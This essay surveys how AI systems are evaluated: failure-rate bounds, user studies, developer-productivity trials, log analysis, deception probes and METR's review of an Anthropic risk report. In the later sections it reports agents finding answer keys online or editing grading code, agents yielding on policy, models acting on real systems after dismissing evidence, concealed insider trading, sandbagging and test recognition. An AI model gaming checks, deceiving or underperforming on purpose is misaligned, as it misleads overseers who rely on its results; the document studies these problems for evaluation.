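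One objection is that developers could train models on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate later scores. The paper replies that researchers could delay publication, restrict access or keep some questions secret, and that a public record of known questions would help developers exclude them from training. The objection is weak for benchmarks whose questions are already public. For secret ones, delayed publication seems a fair compromise, although a question loses much of its value as a test once it is published. The other main objection is the extra work, but testers already have the responses, so most of that work is formatting and storing them.

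If a benchmark publishes only one answer per question, readers can see which tasks a system scoring 90% failed, but not whether it would fail them again.

### What a record without failures proves

Buyers of AI systems often care less about the average than about rare, serious failures. Suppose a system fails none of 3,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this chance to 5% gives:

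(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001

A system that fails once in a thousand uses would therefore pass all 3,000 tests about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, passing all of them is consistent with any failure rate up to about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but these tests can't show that. When a system passes every test and there are more than a few dozen, the upper limit on its failure rate is close to three divided by the number of tests.

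| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

This limit falls slowly as testing continues, whereas the bounds on a drug's probability of benefit can stay wide however large the trial. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or over 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation standards therefore also require flight-critical software to behave predictably under stated operating conditions.

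The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are 30 tasks run 100 times each. Repeating a task is informative if the system fails at random, but adds nothing if the system always fails on certain tasks. In that case the company has only 30 tests, and the system could still fail on 9.5% of tasks. A tester who has not established how a system fails should therefore use the number of tasks as the sample size.

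The tests also have to detect failures. If the grader detects only half of them, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.2%, instead of 0.1%, even when no failures are recorded.

The limit applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Suppose one use in a hundred involves a kind of request that the tests left out, and the system always fails on it. The system would then fail 10,000 times per million uses, ten times the limit, even though it had passed every test. It would fail every time for a customer who makes only that kind of request.

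Rabanser and colleagues regard this as a basic difficulty with general-purpose agents. Engineers normally estimate failure rates for a known pattern of use, but an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. A company with a narrow use for the system can approximate its pattern of use by drawing test tasks at random from its past requests. The limit then holds for requests like those, until customers start asking for something else or the developer changes the model.

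## AI systems observed in use

Researchers usually run a benchmark on an AI system by itself. In use, a person has to decide what to tell the system and what to do with its answer, and things can go wrong at either point.

### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

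Participants imagined being the patient in a medical scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

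| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | A little under half | About the same |

People with a chatbot were no better at choosing what to do than people without one. The group without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

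Some of the loss occurred because people gave the models incomplete information. On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they read the whole scenario. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read, the user's first message left out necessary information. People also had trouble recognizing the right answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 39% were correct, so participants did little better than someone choosing from the suggestions at random.

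The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

The fall from 95% to under 35% partly reflects a difference between the tasks. A model working alone received a description written by doctors that included every important symptom, whereas a chatbot has to ask the patient about symptoms. The participants were also acting, and someone with a real headache might read the answers more carefully. Comparing the randomized groups avoids the difference between tasks, because people in all four groups faced the same scenarios.

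Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually passed. Yet in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did. Their success at naming conditions was unrelated to how well real people did with the same model and scenario.

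Simulated customers have similar faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes an online shop customer service experiment in which changing the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Agents scored lower with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones.

All three models in the medical study are long out of date. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether the people using them would also do better. Later work with clinicians suggests that how people use a model matters a good deal. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues, some of them from OpenAI, studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A tool built on GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes during the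 visit and warned them about possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the two groups showed no clear difference in how many patients later reported feeling better.

GPT-4o helped clinicians in Nairobi but not members of the public in Britain. The clinicians had medical training, and they didn't have to think of the right question because the tool read their notes automatically. Training can't fully explain the difference, because Bean and colleagues cite studies in which doctors with an AI system did hardly better than doctors without one, and worse than the system alone. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will help its patients needs evidence about users like its own, working in the same way.

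### Experienced software developers

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools in early 2025 (Joel Becker and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects, which they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

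The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Like the patients in the SAMSON trial who blamed the statin, the developers could not judge the effect from their own experience. A company that asks its staff whether a tool saves time may be misled in the same way.

The trial tested earlier tools and provides little evidence about current ones. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. It published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026).

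| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considered the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. The trial therefore estimated the average effect on work that developers were still willing to do without AI. As the tools become more useful, it gets harder to find people who will agree to work without them for a fair comparison.

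Neither trial gives good evidence that AI affected some developers differently from others. In the first, Becker and colleagues noted that the one participant with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor worked faster with AI. This is consistent with the tools taking practice, but each developer completed only about 15 tasks, and task times vary enormously. The interval for the whole trial implies that one developer's result had a standard error of roughly 30%. If AI had slowed everyone by exactly 19%, about five of the sixteen would still have appeared faster with it. In the second trial, the estimated effects for returning and new developers differed by only about one standard error.

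A company could copy METR's design by randomly assigning its developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, so that it wouldn't have to rely on results from other people's projects. If its tasks vary as much as those in the first trial, it would need about 240 of them for an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in completion time. A large team could do that in a few weeks. One developer doing two-hour tasks would need about twelve weeks of full-time work, and a new model might be out by then.

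### Equal scores and unequal work

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmark results into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also tests models on work its own staff do, such as planning research projects, designing graphics and drafting short articles. In the first round, six models attempted 11 such tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

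A month later, Hong published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which covers the next versions of these two models and four others. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were almost level at the top of the index, so it would have given someone at Epoch no reason to choose one over the other. On Epoch's own tasks, however, Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

The index may again have hidden differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* separates the earlier pair's results by field. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 on the whole index (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark results also diverge from performance at work because benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade and developers sometimes train models for the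 benchmarks.

The 17-point gap is an average over only 11 tasks. If the gap on individual tasks had a standard deviation of 25 points, the average would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap would then be unlikely to be chance, but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from a few points to more than thirty. It was also measured only on the work of one research organization. A law firm could learn from it that models with equal index scores may perform differently on the firm's work, but not which model would do better.

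The 82% is an average of partial marks, not the share of tasks that Fable 5.2 could take over. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. Two Claude models did match what Epoch would expect from a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre. How much time an 82% result saves depends on how long a person needs to find and fix the other 18%, which the marks don't measure.

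Some newer benchmarks use tasks based on paid work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, examined three of these and expected systems to become more useful as scores rise. They added that the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean a system could do a whole job. In a job, an employee often has to find out what the task is before starting it.

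### A collection of disappointing deployments

The examples so far might suggest that benchmarks regularly mislead buyers. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues this from 28 cases in education, software, healthcare and law, and describes three common faults.

- A score may measure the wrong thing. About 40% of the programs that GitHub's Copilot completed in one study had a known type of security weakness, which tests of whether code runs correctly don't look for.
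- A score may cover too short a time. A student who finishes assignments with a chatbot may do no better in an exam without it.
- An average may hide a group for whom the system works badly. One American health algorithm used patients' past costs to judge their need for care, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used sepsis warning system on patients at a Michigan hospital. Its developer had reported an AUC of at least 0.76, but the researchers found 0.63. The system missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

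But Mondal and Bhardwaj chose cases because systems with good benchmark scores had disappointed in use. They give no search procedure or rule for deciding which deployments to consider. They call the gap "systematic", yet cases chosen this way would all show a gap even if benchmarks were right 99 times out of 100. Published reports of remarkable cures have the same weakness, though they select successes rather than failures.

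The cases also vary in kind. Several concern older, non-generative systems, including the sepsis alerts and a score for predicting reoffending. Others do not describe observed failures. The entry on AI summaries, for example, is an inference, drawn from memory research, that students probably learn less from reading a summary than from recalling the material themselves. The collection is more useful as a list of things to check than as evidence of how often deployments fail.

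Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring a system by how it changes what people can do:

utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Mondal and Bhardwaj want separate figures for different users, goals and periods. Their formula measures how much a person's performance changes over time, which is close to the individual effect but equals it only if the person would otherwise have stayed the same. A junior programmer usually improves over six months with or without AI. If her test score rises by 10 points with an assistant and would have risen by 15 without one, the formula gives a gain of 10 even though the assistant reduced her improvement by 5 points. They also allow a comparison with unassisted work at the same point in time, which is better, but a company would still need a control group to find out how much she would have learned without the assistant.

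### What happened during the run

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps on a task, but a benchmark usually records only whether it succeeded. The log of a run contains the instructions, the agent's actions, its tools' responses and often its written reasoning. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody can interpret a score properly without examining the logs.

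Researchers studied runs by 13 models on the airline tasks from τ-bench, which require agents to follow the airline's policy. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed or on which the better agents did worse. Language models then judged whether each answer should have counted as correct, and the researchers checked every task. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

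The researchers counted a task as solved only if an agent succeeded on all five attempts. The average score was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks, so agents must have scored about 1.6% on the faulty ones. An airline that relied on the published score would have thought the agents about half as reliable as they were on tasks with a clear right answer.

The logs also revealed a weakness that was not visible in the scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the customer keeps pressing for something the policy forbids, such as a refund. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo broke the policy about four times as often in these tasks. Thirteen tasks are too few to measure that ratio precisely, and a language model identified the violations. Still, real customers would soon discover which agent gives in more easily, so an airline would want to know beforehand.

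Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from other evaluations in which reading the logs changed how a result should be interpreted. Some agents had found the answers to a benchmark online or altered the code that graded them, so their scores were too high. Other scores were too low because of grading mistakes, including one that lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by about 16%. Failures that count equally can also differ greatly in seriousness. One coding agent may fail because of a typing error, and another because it deletes a whole branch of the project.

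A shortcut that works may count as success on a finished job, but a benchmark score is useful to a company only as a forecast. An agent that passed by finding the answer key online will have no answer key at work. A practical objection to reading logs is that people can't read millions of steps, and the language models that read for them make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and they advise checking a sample of the models' judgments by hand.

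A company's own logs are better still, because they come from the deployment it wants to know about. It could run an agent for a month with a person approving each action, then check the logs for refunds that the person stopped. By the rule for records without failures, 300 independent cases with no bad refund would still be consistent with a bad-refund rate of up to 1%. The logs might also show near misses, which a count of bad refunds would leave out.

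Even detailed logs can mislead if an agent acts differently in tests than in real work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They saw evidence that the systems were real but discounted it. What testers tell a model about its situation is therefore a condition of the test, and the results may be a poor guide to how the model will act at a company that tells it something different.

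### Evidence from inside a model

Knowing how a model works might help predict what it will do in a new setting. Researchers can record all of a language model's internal numbers, change one, and run the model again on the same input. If the answer changes as they expected, they have good evidence that the number helps produce the answer.

Jing Huang and colleagues used this method to make forecasts in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). For several kinds of task, including recalling facts and following instructions, they identified internal values that a model used to work out its answer. They then used those values to predict whether the model would answer correctly on inputs unlike the ones they had studied. As expected, these predictions were more accurate than predictions from internal signals that had only correlated with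 correct answers, since a correlation can disappear in a new setting even when the causal process stays the same. However, the method only works if researchers already have a good idea of how the model does the task, and nobody has that for an agent handling a month of customer complaints.

It takes less work to look for a useful signal without explaining how the model produces or uses it. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula that turns a model's internal numbers into a score for dishonesty. They trained it on simple examples, such as true and false statements made on instruction, then tried it on new situations where the model, Llama 3.3 70B, hid insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test.

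The probe's AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, depending on the situation. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Those figures are impressive for situations so different from the training examples, but they would not be enough for a company that had to act on each warning. If one response in a thousand were deceptive, the company would get about ten false warnings for every correct one.

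| Among a million responses | Number | Flagged by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 1,000 | At least 950 |
| Honest | 999,000 | About 9,990 |

Only about one in eleven flagged responses would be deceptive, and up to 50 deceptive responses would be missed. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that such probes were promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence. They had tested one model, on scenarios designed to bring out deception. The probe also monitors the model as it responds, so a company can use it to flag possible deception during a deployment but not to predict beforehand how often the model will deceive customers.

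Neither study provides a chain of tested steps like the one behind KJ's gene editor. Researchers usually know only a few of the many steps that lead to a language model's output. Internal evidence can't currently replace behavioural tests, but it can add to them, particularly when a model might behave well only because it recognizes a test.

### METR's review of a risk report

Claims about events that nobody has observed are the hardest to justify. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judged that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It based this judgment on its view that the models were unlikely to be capable of much harmful activity without detection, on its experience with earlier models, and on direct tests of the new models' behaviour. It acknowledged that models might recognize tests more often than it believed,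 and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they grew larger.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the models it had in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. They thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose, because of examples left out of the public version.

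The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. METR had more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was published in November and covered the section on AI systems that speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

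Evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe has an advantage over a good safety record. Catastrophes are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence about a model's aims. But if a catastrophe would require an ability the model lacks, the model can't cause one in any deployment, whatever its aims and whether or not it recognizes a test. By the same reasoning, codeine won't work for a patient who lacks the enzyme it depends on.

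The argument holds only if the model lacks the ability, though, and testers could wrongly conclude that it does if the model deliberately did badly on their tests. METR's October judgment about the July models also may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, because a newer model may be able to do what the older ones could not.
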